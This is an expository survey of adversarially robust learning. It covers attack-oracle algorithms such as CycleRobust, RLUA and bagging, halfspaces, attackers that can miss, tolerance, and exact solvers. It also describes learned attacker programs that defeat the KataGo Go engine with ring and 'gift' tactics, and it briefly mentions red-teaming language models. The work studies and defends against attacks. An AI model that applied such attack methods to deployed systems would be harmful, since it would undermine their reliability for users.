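A learner that may output a predictor outside the class can solve the small example by labeling everything +1. It can get this predictor by taking the majority vote of any three different members of the class, because at most one member labels any given point −1. CycleRobust finds the same predictor immediately if it uses the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which proposes it first for this class.

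Ordinary learning theory relies on training error being close to true error for every predictor in the class at once. This holds when the predictors can make only a limited variety of mistakes. In this construction, the labels vary little, but the sets of inputs on which the predictors are not robust can form any pattern of the chosen size. The construction therefore rules out a general proof that low robust training error leads to low robust risk. Because the class is artificial, it doesn't show why adversarially trained networks often do much worse on new data than on their training data.

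The positive result in the 2019 paper uses a vote among many RERM predictors. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ examples, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and predictors. It is the size of the largest set of predictors for which every combination of answers occurs at some point. For thresholds it is 1. In their 2020 paper on non-robust learners, Montasser and colleagues note that $d^*$ is always below $2^{d+1}$. Some classes come close to this limit, but for linear predictors and some neural networks, $d^*$ equals $d$ or is at most a fixed power of $d$.

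### RLUA

The 2021 paper adapts the voting method to a learner that has only the attack oracle. The resulting algorithm, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), has four steps:

1. Run CycleRobust on every small subset of the training set and keep all the resulting predictors. The size of the subsets depends on $d$ and $d^*$.
2. For each training example, use the oracle to collect a finite list of perturbations that can stand in for the whole of $U(x)$.
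3. Give all the listed perturbations equal weight. In each round, draw a few of them at random according to their weights, look up the training examples they came from, and take the predictor that CycleRobust produced for those examples. Then reduce the weight of every perturbation that this predictor labels correctly, so that later rounds concentrate on the others.
4. Pick a small random selection of the predictors from step 3 and output their majority vote. If the vote is not robust on the whole training set, pick again.

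Step 2 works because many perturbations are interchangeable. Two perturbations of an example have the same type if exactly the same predictors from step 1 mislabel them. Any vote among those predictors gives both the same label, so the learner needs only one perturbation of each type. To find a new type, the learner submits an artificial predictor that is correct only on the types already on its list. The oracle must then return a perturbation of a new type or certify that none is left. In principle, $p$ predictors could produce $2^p$ types, but the dual VC dimension $d^*$ limits the number to roughly $p^{d^*}$.

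Step 3 is boosting, a standard way of combining mediocre predictors into an accurate vote. Each chosen predictor is correct on at least two thirds of the current weight, so after enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the predictors are correct on each listed perturbation. The random selection in step 4 changes this share by less than 1/18, so it stays above one half and the final vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example. The vote depends on only a few training examples, so a compression argument similar to the one for CycleRobust bounds its robust risk on new data.

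Ignoring logarithmic factors, RLUA needs

$$m \approx \frac{d\,d^{*2} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \text{ examples} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \approx 2^{d^2 d^{*2}}\,\ell \text{ oracle calls.}$$

The number of examples no longer depends on $\ell$, but the number of calls is enormous. With 1,000 training examples and subsets of ten, step 1 alone would run CycleRobust about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ times. Montasser and colleagues reduce the number of calls by running RLUA on small samples and boosting the results a second time, but the exponential factor remains, and it is about $2^{10{,}000}$ if $d$ and $d^*$ are both 10. RLUA establishes how many examples are enough, but it requires too many calls to run on a realistic problem.

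### When no predictor in the class is fully robust

CycleRobust and RLUA both assume that some predictor in $H$ has zero robust risk. For the agnostic setting, the 2021 paper gives a fairly efficient but imprecise algorithm and a precise but extremely inefficient one.

The less demanding algorithm is a version of Weighted Majority, a classical online algorithm. For a finite class, it starts by giving every predictor the same weight. It sends the weighted majority vote to the oracle with each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, the algorithm reduces the weight of every predictor that mislabels it. These predictors hold at least half of the total weight, so each counterexample shrinks the total by at least a fixed proportion. The best predictor loses weight only when it is wrong, which limits how often the vote can fail. For infinite classes, the algorithm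 runs the same procedure on many simulated runs of the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

The learned predictor's robust risk is at most twice the lowest in $H$, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best predictor in the class has a robust risk of 5%, the learned predictor's is at most 10% plus $\varepsilon$. Up to constant factors, the algorithm needs $m = (\ell\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples and $m^2$ oracle calls.

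The other algorithm removes the factor of two. It runs CycleRobust on all $2^m$ subsets of the training set to find the largest one on which full robustness is possible, then applies the realizable method to that subset. For 100 examples, the search takes about $10^{30}$ runs.

### Voting with far fewer calls

Two papers from 2026 greatly reduced these costs using bagging, in which a learner trains predictors on random resamples of its data and takes a vote. In August, Montasser proved that a majority vote of RERM predictors achieves a robust risk of order

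$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

in the realizable setting. The number of examples is thus linear in $d$, whereas the 2019 bound could be exponential in $d$ because of the factor $d^*$. The vote needs only about $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$ predictors, compared with roughly $m^d$ calls to RERM in the older method. Developers could also train all the predictors in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the previous one.

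Voting helps because it limits what the adversary gains by seeing the predictors before choosing a perturbation. If the adversary had to fix one perturbation for each input before seeing any predictor, the learner would face an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$, and each RERM predictor would usually do well. An adversary that sees a single predictor first can pick a perturbation that fools that predictor, which is how proper learners fail on the 30 inputs. To defeat a vote, the adversary needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the predictors. Montasser shows that on most examples, even the perturbation that fools the most predictors fools only a small share of them.

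The number of calls to RERM cannot be much lower. In ordinary learning, a vote among only three predictors can be optimal, but Montasser constructs classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ for which $d^*-1$ calls are too few. With that many calls, the robust risk is above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however large the training set.

For $d=1$, two calls are therefore not enough. For any two predictors returned in the construction, there is a pair of points where one predictor labels both points −1 and the other labels both +1. The robust predictor, which RERM probably hasn't returned, labels one point +1 and the other −1. Because the points are randomly shuffled, combining the two returned predictors cannot reveal which point has which label.

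These bounds count calls to RERM, which is more powerful than an attack oracle. A learner with only the attack oracle can replace RERM with CycleRobust, which also produces a predictor that is robust on all the examples it receives. Montasser notes that this reduces the number of attack-oracle calls from exponential in $d$ and $d^*$ to polynomial in them, times a factor of $\ell$, which answers a question the 2021 paper left open. The lower bound for thresholds shows that the factor $\ell$ cannot be removed in general.

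The substitution requires some extra examples because CycleRobust may output a vote among members of $H$, and such votes form a richer class with VC dimension up to about $d\,d^*$. Putting this dimension into Montasser's bound gives the last row of the table, which compares the three methods in the realizable setting and omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\delta$.

| Method using only the attack oracle | Examples | Oracle calls |
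|---|---|---|
| CycleRobust | $\ell/\varepsilon$ | $\ell^2/\varepsilon$ |
| RLUA | $d\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon$ | $2^{d^2d^{*2}}\,\ell$, plus lower-order terms |
| Bagging with CycleRobust | $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ | $d\,d^{*2}\,\ell/\varepsilon$ |

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same linear bound independently, with a different form of bagging and a short counting proof. Their method keeps each training example with probability one half, runs RERM on what remains, and takes the vote over all $2^m$ possible selections. (A random sample of the selections works nearly as well.)

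The proof leaves out each training example in turn and counts how often the majority vote of predictors trained on the others is not robust on the omitted example. Call this number $q$, and fix one successful perturbation for each of these $q$ examples. At least half of the selections that omit such an example must produce predictors that mislabel its perturbation, since otherwise the vote would be correct. Therefore, at least 1/16 of the selections produce a predictor that mislabels at least $q/5$ of the $q$ perturbations.

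But a predictor can mislabel a perturbation only if its selection omitted the corresponding example. Any given pattern of $q/5$ mistakes therefore requires $q/5$ specific omissions, which happen together in only a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the selections. The VC dimension limits the number of patterns to about $(eq/d)^d$. If $q$ were much larger than $d$, all these patterns together would cover less than one selection in 16. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that $q$ is at most $60d$, whatever the size of the training set. For thresholds, including those on a continuous line, about 6,000 examples therefore give an expected robust risk of at most 1%.

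They also obtain the optimal rate in the agnostic setting, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. A simple majority vote is too crude in this setting, so they use held-out examples to choose what share of the votes the label 1 requires. This takes on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, the same as in ordinary learning. If $U$ is known, robustness thus adds at most a constant factor to the number of examples needed in the worst case over distributions.

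For a particular distribution, robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning. The 2019 paper describes a case from Schmidt and colleagues with two spherical clouds of points in $n$ dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning there, but robust learning needs at least about $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. This is compatible with the worst-case result, which allows for distributions on which ordinary learning is just as hard.

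### Halfspaces

A halfspace labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its $n$ numbers. The class of halfspaces has VC dimension about $n$, but its Littlestone dimension over the real numbers is infinite because it includes thresholds on a line. A learner with only an attack oracle therefore cannot handle every $U$ within a fixed number of calls. Limited precision removes this obstacle, as it does for thresholds. If $b$ bits are enough to write down the weights, a learner that uses majority vote needs at most $b$ counterexamples, but each prediction requires a vote among up to $2^b$ halfspaces.

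*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) replaces the vote with the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for finding a point in a convex set. The halfspace with weights $w$ is robust on a training example $(x,y)$ if $y\langle w,z\rangle > 0$ for every $z$ in $U(x)$, where $\langle w,z\rangle$ is the weighted sum. Each of these conditions is linear in $w$, so the weights that satisfy all of them form a convex set.

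The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains this set and tests the weights at its centre on every training example. If the oracle certifies every example, the algorithm stops. If it returns a counterexample $z$, the weights violate the condition for $z$. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the other half in a smaller ellipsoid. It needs on the order of $n^2b$ such steps, each with at most $m$ oracle calls. That can be $n^2$ times as many counterexamples as the majority vote needs, but every step is fast. The dependence on $b$ is unavoidable in the oracle model, since finding one of $2^b$ thresholds takes about $b$ calls.

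For halfspaces, a perfect attack oracle is often easy to build. If the adversary may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation is the familiar one that moves every number by the full $\varepsilon$, and

$$\min_{z \in U(x)} y\langle w,z\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle - \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n |w_i|.$$

If this is positive, the halfspace is robust on the example. Otherwise, the worst perturbation is a counterexample. For other convex perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues build the attack oracle from a separation oracle, which either confirms that a point lies in $U(x)$ or returns a hyperplane that separates the point from $U(x)$. They also prove that any efficient method for computing the robust loss of every halfspace can be used to build an efficient approximate separation oracle, so requiring a separation oracle is close to the weakest possible assumption. Nonconvex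 sets add no difficulty in principle, because a halfspace that is correct on all of $U(x)$ is also correct on the convex hull of $U(x)$.

Proper learning also works for halfspaces when the perturbation sets are balls or other symmetric convex sets of a fixed shape. The sets of examples on which halfspaces are not robust then have a VC dimension of at most $n+1$, so low robust training error leads to low robust risk, given enough examples. For balls, the 2020 paper also gives an efficient algorithm for data in which each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability below one half.

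The ellipsoid method also applies to halfspaces over computed features, which label $x$ by a weighted sum of the entries of some $\varphi(x)$. The learner then needs a separation oracle for the convex hull of $\varphi(U(x))$, the set of feature vectors the adversary can produce. Even if $U(x)$ is a ball, $\varphi(U(x))$ can have a complicated shape, and its convex hull may not have an efficient separation oracle.

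## Learning from an attacker that can miss

Practical attacks are searches that can fail, so some of their certificates are false. To see what a learner can still achieve, Montasser and colleagues replace the perfect oracle in their 2021 paper with an arbitrary attacker $A$. The attacker takes a predictor $h$ and a labelled example $(x,y)$ and returns a point $A(h,(x,y))$. If $h$ labels this point wrongly, the attack has succeeded. If not, either no successful perturbation exists or $A$ failed to find one. The attacker may also make random choices, as many gradient attacks do when they pick a starting point, so two attacks on the same example can give different results.

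### Error against a particular attacker

The learner's goal is now a low error against future attacks by $A$:

$$\mathrm{err}_A(h;D) = \Pr\big[\,h(A(h,(x,y))) \neq y\,\big],$$

where the probability covers both the fresh example and the attacker's random choices. If $A$ returns only members of $U(x)$, this error cannot exceed the robust risk, and the difference between the two is the probability of a false certificate:

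$$R_U(h;D) = \mathrm{err}_A(h;D) + \Pr\big[\,h \text{ has a successful perturbation in } U(x) \text{ but } A \text{ misses}\,\big].$$

In the example with eight thresholds and an oracle that always missed the input 6, CycleRobust ended with $h_6$, which has zero error against that oracle but a robust risk of 0.5.

Knowing the hit rate of $A$ would give an upper bound on the robust risk. If $A$ succeeds on at least half of the examples that have a successful perturbation, the robust risk is at most twice the error against $A$. But the hit rate must be measured on the trained predictor. Training against $A$ favours predictors on which $A$ misses, so a hit rate measured on another predictor may be far too high.

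### Why surviving the training attacks is not enough

A low error against $A$ on the training set doesn't guarantee even a low error against $A$ on new examples. In ordinary learning, the argument that these two errors are close relies on testing all predictors on the same labelled points, but $A$ chooses each point after seeing the predictor. Two predictors that agree almost everywhere can therefore have very different errors against $A$.

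In this example, a class contains 10,000 predictors that all mislabel the same perturbation of every input. Each predictor differs from the others only at a single point unique to it. The class has VC dimension 1, and every predictor in it has a robust risk of 1. The attacker $A$ finds the error on half of the examples, as if by a separate coin toss for each pair of predictor and example. Any one predictor survives ten training attacks, meaning $A$ misses its error every time, with probability 1/1,024, so about ten of the 10,000 survive all of them. A trainer that searches the class for a predictor that survives every attack will probably find one, but $A$ will still succeed against it on half of all new examples.

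The proof for CycleRobust also doesn't show whether learning works with an attacker that can miss, because it assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same query. A randomized attacker can give different answers.

### The longest survivor

Montasser and colleagues solve this by reusing their 2020 algorithm with $A$ in place of the perfect oracle. As before, each predictor is tested only on fresh examples, and the online learner changes it only after a successful attack. The algorithm outputs the first predictor to survive $s = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{\ell}{\delta}$ attacks in a row. They trace this longest-survivor technique to Gallant's 1986 work.

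A predictor whose error against $A$ is above $\varepsilon$ survives $s$ independent attacks with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^s \le e^{-\varepsilon s} = \delta/\ell$. The online learner changes its predictor at most $\ell$ times, where $\ell$ is the Littlestone dimension of $H$. If it makes all $\ell$ changes, its final predictor makes no mistakes, so at most $\ell$ of its predictors can have an error above $\varepsilon$. The probability that any of these survives $s$ attacks is at most $\delta$. This bound holds even if $A$ behaves differently against each predictor, because each one is tested on fresh examples.

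By Theorem 12 of the 2021 paper, the output has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ against $A$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bounds on examples and calls are the same as with a perfect oracle, each on the order of $\ell\log(\ell/\delta)/\varepsilon$. In the earlier case of a million thresholds, a predictor has to survive 600 attacks in a row. There are at most 21 such runs, or 12,600 attacks in total, which is about half the paper's bound.

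The algorithm also handles the 10,000 predictors if the class contains one more predictor that is fully robust. The first time $A$ succeeds, it reveals an error that all 10,000 share. The online learner then discards them all, so $A$ cannot later miss an error in one of them.

The theorem as stated assumes only that some predictor in $H$ has zero error against $A$. The proof makes the stronger assumption that some predictor has zero robust risk, and it needs an assumption of this kind. A predictor may have zero error against $A$ merely because $A$ fails to find the points that fool it. The points that $A$ finds against other predictors could then fool this one too, so the online learner might receive labels that no predictor in $H$ matches in full, and its limit of $\ell$ mistakes would no longer apply.

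Montasser and colleagues leave open the agnostic setting and the question of whether the number of examples could depend on the VC dimension alone. RLUA achieves that dependence with a perfect oracle, but if the oracle wrongly certified that no perturbation succeeds, RLUA would stop adding to its list of perturbations too early.

With the eight thresholds, an attacker that misses the input 6 never succeeds against $h_6$, so the algorithm outputs $h_6$ after 410 failed attacks in a row. The guarantee holds, since the error against $A$ is zero, but it is of little use because the robust risk is still 0.5.

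### Updating after every successful attack

A learner that keeps learning while its predictor is in use can get a guarantee against every attacker. In the same paper's online model, the attacker knows the current predictor and receives a stream of fresh examples. The attacker perturbs each one, and the learner sees only the perturbed input. The learner predicts a label, is then shown the correct one, and may update its predictor.

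By Theorem 8, if some predictor in $H$ has zero robust risk, no attacker can succeed more than $\ell$ times in total against the best online learner, because every successful attack is a mistake in Littlestone's game. This limit holds regardless of the attacker's skill or consistency. If a weak attacker improves or a stronger one replaces it, the limit applies to their combined successes. On the eight thresholds, a new attacker that finds the input 6 succeeds once against $h_6$. The learner then moves to $h_5$, and no attack succeeds again.

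For this to work, the learner has to notice every successful attack, obtain the correct label and update its predictor. Montasser and colleagues suggest that this may be realistic for a predictor that runs in the cloud or on devices that accept updates. The theorem limits the number of successful attacks but not their timing, so even years without one don't prove that the learner has finished learning. For large networks, the only general bound on $\ell$ is also too high to be of much use.

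For thresholds, no learner can do much better. Montasser and colleagues reuse the line with a hidden cut to show that some attacker can force about ten successes on the 1,048,575 points, even if the learner knows the distribution $D$ exactly. For an arbitrary class, they prove only that an attacker can force on the order of $\log\log \ell$ successes. They don't know whether extra unperturbed data would help with classes other than thresholds.

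Neither theorem guarantees that a finished predictor will withstand a stronger attacker that appears after training. Theorem 12's guarantee for a finished predictor covers only attacks by $A$. Theorem 8 covers all attackers, but it requires the learner to keep updating. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to image defences that later attacks broke. They argue that a method that accepts any attacker as a black box could at least shorten the time needed to turn a new attack into a defence. Developers can also run all known attacks together and treat the combination as $A$, but the guarantee then covers only that combination.

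### Attacks that search too small a region

An attack can also miss errors because it searches too small a region, even if it finds every error within that region. Gourdeau and colleagues study an oracle that finds every error within $\lambda$ bit flips of a training example and an adversary who can make $\rho$ flips. They use exact-in-the-ball robustness and require distribution-free learning, in which one learner must succeed for every distribution $D$.

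If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\rho$, even by a single flip, no number of examples or queries makes distribution-free robust learning possible for conjunctions or any class that contains them, such as halfspaces. The earlier example with two conjunctions is a case of this theorem. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to any class with two rules that agree everywhere within $\lambda$ of some point but disagree somewhere else. Moving that point towards the disagreement eventually puts the disagreement just outside the oracle's radius $\lambda$ but within the adversary's radius $\rho$. If $D$ puts all its weight on the resulting point, the learner can only guess which rule is true.

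If $\lambda$ equals $\rho$, learning becomes possible. For a finite class $C$, the learner needs about $m = (\ln|C| + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples and at most on the order of $m\ell$ queries. Some classes also have fast algorithms. For halfspaces on $n$ bits with integer weights whose absolute values sum to at most $W$, Gourdeau and colleagues use Winnow, a classical online algorithm, and need on the order of $m W^2 \log n$ queries.

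The impossibility result depends on a very unusual distribution that produces the same input every time. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that when neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities, a learner can learn monotone conjunctions (those that only require certain bits to be 1) from random examples alone, provided the adversary flips no more than about $\log n$ bits. Beyond that, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of flips, even under the uniform distribution. A search radius that is slightly too small therefore rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but it need not prevent learning on a particular data set.

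The result doesn't carry over directly to constant-in-the-ball robustness, which Montasser and colleagues use. Under that definition, a learner that knows the adversary's radius also knows which label it must give throughout the ball. But if $U$ is unknown, a blind spot can cause similar errors. On the line with the hidden cut, suppose the attacker never returns any of nine neighbouring points, and the cut is equally likely to lie at any of the ten places between and beside them. The attacker's answers are the same in all ten cases, so a predictor can be robust in at most one. In the other nine, it fails on at least one of the two equally common examples. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 0.45, even though the attacker can return all but nine of a million points.

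### Uncertain perturbation sets and tolerance

Other models relax what the learner must know about $U$, or how closely its result must match the best predictor. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) describes work by Lechner and colleagues on uncertain perturbation sets, where the learner knows only that the true set belongs to a large collection. Learning is still possible if the collection or the class $H$ has enough structure and the learner has additional oracles, such as a perfect attack oracle. One helpful structure is a collection in which each set contains the one before it, like balls of increasing radius. A predictor that is robust to one set is then robust to all the smaller ones. This model still needs an attacker that never misses.

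Learning with tolerance instead compares the learner with predictors that face a stronger adversary. Let $U(x)$ be a ball of radius $r$ and $V(x)$ a ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ around the same input. The learner's output $\hat h$ must satisfy

$$R_U(\hat h; D) \le \inf_{h \in H} R_V(h; D) + \varepsilon,$$

so it has to withstand the smaller perturbations about as well as the best predictor in $H$ withstands the larger ones. In the realizable case, Ashtiani and colleagues achieve this in two steps. They run RERM with the larger balls and then smooth the resulting predictor, so that each input receives the label that the predictor gives to most of a ball of radius $\gamma r$ around it.

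Smoothing removes the isolated errors that defeat proper learners. An adversary can fool the smoothed predictor at a point $z$ only if the original predictor is wrong on at least half of the small ball around $z$. These errors fill at least a fixed fraction of $V(x)$, so some finite set of test points in $V(x)$ must include one of them. With $k$ test points per input, the patterns of failure have a VC dimension of at most about $d\log k$, and ordinary learning theory applies. The number of examples needed is linear in $d$, in the number of input dimensions and in $\log(1/\gamma)$.

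An attacker could therefore miss small isolated errors without harm, because the proof requires RERM to succeed only on the test points. But there are far too many test points to check. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and $\gamma = 0.1$, the small ball takes up about one part in $10^{3199}$ of the larger one, so there are roughly that many test points. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of this count, but an attacker would have to search all the points.

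With the linear bounds of August and September 2026, tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case. Its remaining advantage is a simpler learner, which uses one call to RERM and a local vote instead of a vote among many predictors. The smoothing step is unavoidable, because Ashtiani and colleagues prove that even with tolerance and Euclidean balls, some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be learned by any learner that must output a member of the class.

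### Go programs trained against learned attackers

Experiments with the game Go suggest what happens when developers train repeatedly against an attacker that can miss. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and at 64 visits or more it plays better than any human. Here the attacker is another program, its legal moves take the place of the perturbation set, and a win counts as a successful attack.

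*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run its network on any position, but had no access to the weights. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. A human can easily prevent this by capturing the small group first.

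KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on this attack, and the new networks resisted the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against these networks. They also ran nine rounds of their own adversarial training, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the team then trained the attacker further against the improved network.

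The table shows how often newly trained attackers won and how much compute they used, as a share of the compute used to train the defended network. If an attacker's training started from an earlier attacker, the figure includes the earlier attacker's compute.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before adversarial training | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
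| May 2023 | Ring attack | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | Ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |

After the nine rounds, the network lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. This resembles the guarantee of Theorem 12, including in how it breaks down when the attacker changes. The separately trained attacker had no access to the networks from earlier rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack, but still found a new form of that attack. Its training took 1,401 V100 GPU-days, compared with 28,296 for the defended network.

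The defence did make attacks harder. That attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, whereas the original attacker still won 72% of games against the undefended network at ten million visits. But the ninth attacker shows that more search is not a complete defence. The defence also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network beat the defended one in 66% of games.

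The attackers mostly varied the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human defender but were enough to make the network fail. The exception is the "gift" attack, which gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program that uses a vision transformer, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo's convolutional design.

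None of this contradicts the online theorem. Nobody has shown that this class of networks includes a fully robust player, and training by gradient steps doesn't guarantee a limit on mistakes. Even with such a limit, nine rounds could be far too few. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but the bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. More varied attackers may help. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of language models, training against learned attackers improved robustness on held-out tests, and pitting an attacker against several models at once made its attacks more diverse.

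The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can still beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. Ke claimed this works even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage, but gave no match results.

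## Exact solvers as oracles for small neural networks

For small neural networks, an exact solver can serve as a perfect attack oracle. Given enough time, it either returns a successful perturbation or proves that none exists. Researchers have used such solvers to measure how often faster, heuristic attacks miss perturbations that exist. But a solver can take days on a single input, and complexity theory suggests that no exact solver will be fast on every network.

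### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum $v$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(v,0)$, so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $v$. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a successful perturbation in a ball around a given input is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is the perturbation, and checking it takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

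The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions such as "$p$ is true" or "$q$ is false". The question is whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The proof turns this into a question about a network:

1. Give the network one input number for each variable. Start from the point where every number is ½ and let the adversary change each by up to ½, so that the perturbation set contains every point with coordinates between 0 and 1.
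2. Treat a number above ½ as "true" and any other as "false". Two ReLU units can do this rounding. If $\mu$ is the smallest positive value that $v$ can take at the computer's precision, then $\text{step}(v) = \big[\max(v,0) - \max(v-\mu,0)\big]/\mu$ is 0 when $v \le 0$ and 1 when $v > 0$.
3. Build the logical operations from the same function. "Not $p$" is $1-p$, "$p$ or $q$" is $\text{step}(p+q)$, and "$p$ and $q$" is $\text{step}(p+q-1)$.
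4. Make the network output the label 0 at the starting point. Everywhere else, make it output 1 exactly when the rounded numbers satisfy the formula.

A successful perturbation exists exactly when the 3SAT formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast perfect attack on ReLU networks would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

Certifying that no successful perturbation exists is coNP-complete. If a network is not robust, a successful perturbation proves it and can be checked quickly. But unless NP = coNP, some robust networks have no proof of robustness that can be checked quickly.

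Robust training is harder still in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi consider a single training example $x$, a network $f_\theta$ and a rule for which parameters $\theta$ are allowed. (Without such a rule, setting every weight to zero would do, because the network would then give every input the same label.) The trainer has to decide whether

$$\text{some allowed } \theta \text{ has } f_\theta(z) = f_\theta(x) \text{ for every } z \in U(x).$$

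The proof reuses the 3SAT network but splits the variables into two groups. The parameters set the first group and the adversary's input sets the second. The parameters are robust if their assignment to the first group leaves the adversary no way to satisfy the formula.

This problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of problems that an NP procedure can solve with an oracle for NP questions. An attack oracle answers NP questions. If a trainer with an attack oracle could always find robust parameters quickly, then $\Sigma_2^P$ and the classes above it would collapse into one, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The result is compatible with CycleRobust's modest number of oracle calls, because that count excludes the online learner's own computation. Finding a predictor that fits all the counterexamples so far can be intractable even when an oracle supplies them.

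These are worst-case results, and the proofs use networks built as logic circuits, which nobody would train in practice. For some simpler predictors, such as halfspaces under small changes to each input coordinate, a formula gives the worst perturbation. Marro and Lombardi argue that the worst-case results still help explain why attackers keep breaking published defences, since an attacker needs to find only one perturbation that works, while the trainer has to rule out all of them. This is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it for networks trained on real data.

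Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence that avoids the hard training problem by running an exact attack on every input the network receives. If the attack finds a point within $\varepsilon$ that has a different label, the system rejects the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. If an adversary changes $x$ into a misclassified point $z$ within $\varepsilon$, then $x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $z$ and has a different label, so the system rejects $z$. Defeating this check with changes larger than $\varepsilon$ is again $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. However, the defence requires an NP-hard computation for every input, and it also rejects unaltered inputs near a decision boundary.

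### A solver at work on two units

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how a solver works:

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \qquad g = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The network gives the correct label when the score $g$ is positive. The original input is $(0,0)$, and the adversary may change each number by up to $r$. Suppose first that $r = 1$.

The solver first bounds each unit's output. Both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and the score is at least $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$. This calculation, called interval arithmetic, is fast but inconclusive here, because it treats the two units as if they could both reach 2 at the same input.

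Next, the solver writes each unit as a set of linear constraints with an on-off switch $s$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the following form for a unit whose weighted sum $v$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$:

$$h \ge v, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le v - l(1-s), \qquad h \le u\,s, \qquad s \in \{0,1\}.$$

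The constraints force $h$ to be 0 when $s = 0$ and to equal $v$ when $s = 1$. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A unit needs no switch if the bounds already show that it is always on or always off.

Linear programs without whole-number variables are much easier to solve, so the solver first lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1. In the example, this relaxation allows each unit to output up to $(v+2)/2$. The two outputs then sum to at most $x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3, so the score is at least −0.5. The relaxed minimum occurs at $x_1 = 1$, but the real network's score there is 0.5, so it is not a counterexample. The solver therefore branches by fixing one switch at 0 or 1 and solving each case separately.

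| Case | Largest relaxed $h_1 + h_2$ | Lower bound on score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches free | 3 | −0.5 | Undecided |
| Unit 1 off | 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| Unit 1 on | 3 | −0.5 | Undecided, so split again |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| Both units on | 2 | 0.5 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover every possible input, so the network is robust for $r = 1$. For $r = 1.5$, the first relaxation gives a point with $x_1 = 1.5$. The network's actual score there is −0.5, so the solver returns a counterexample without branching. A binary search over $r$ finds the exact distance to the decision boundary, which is 1.25.

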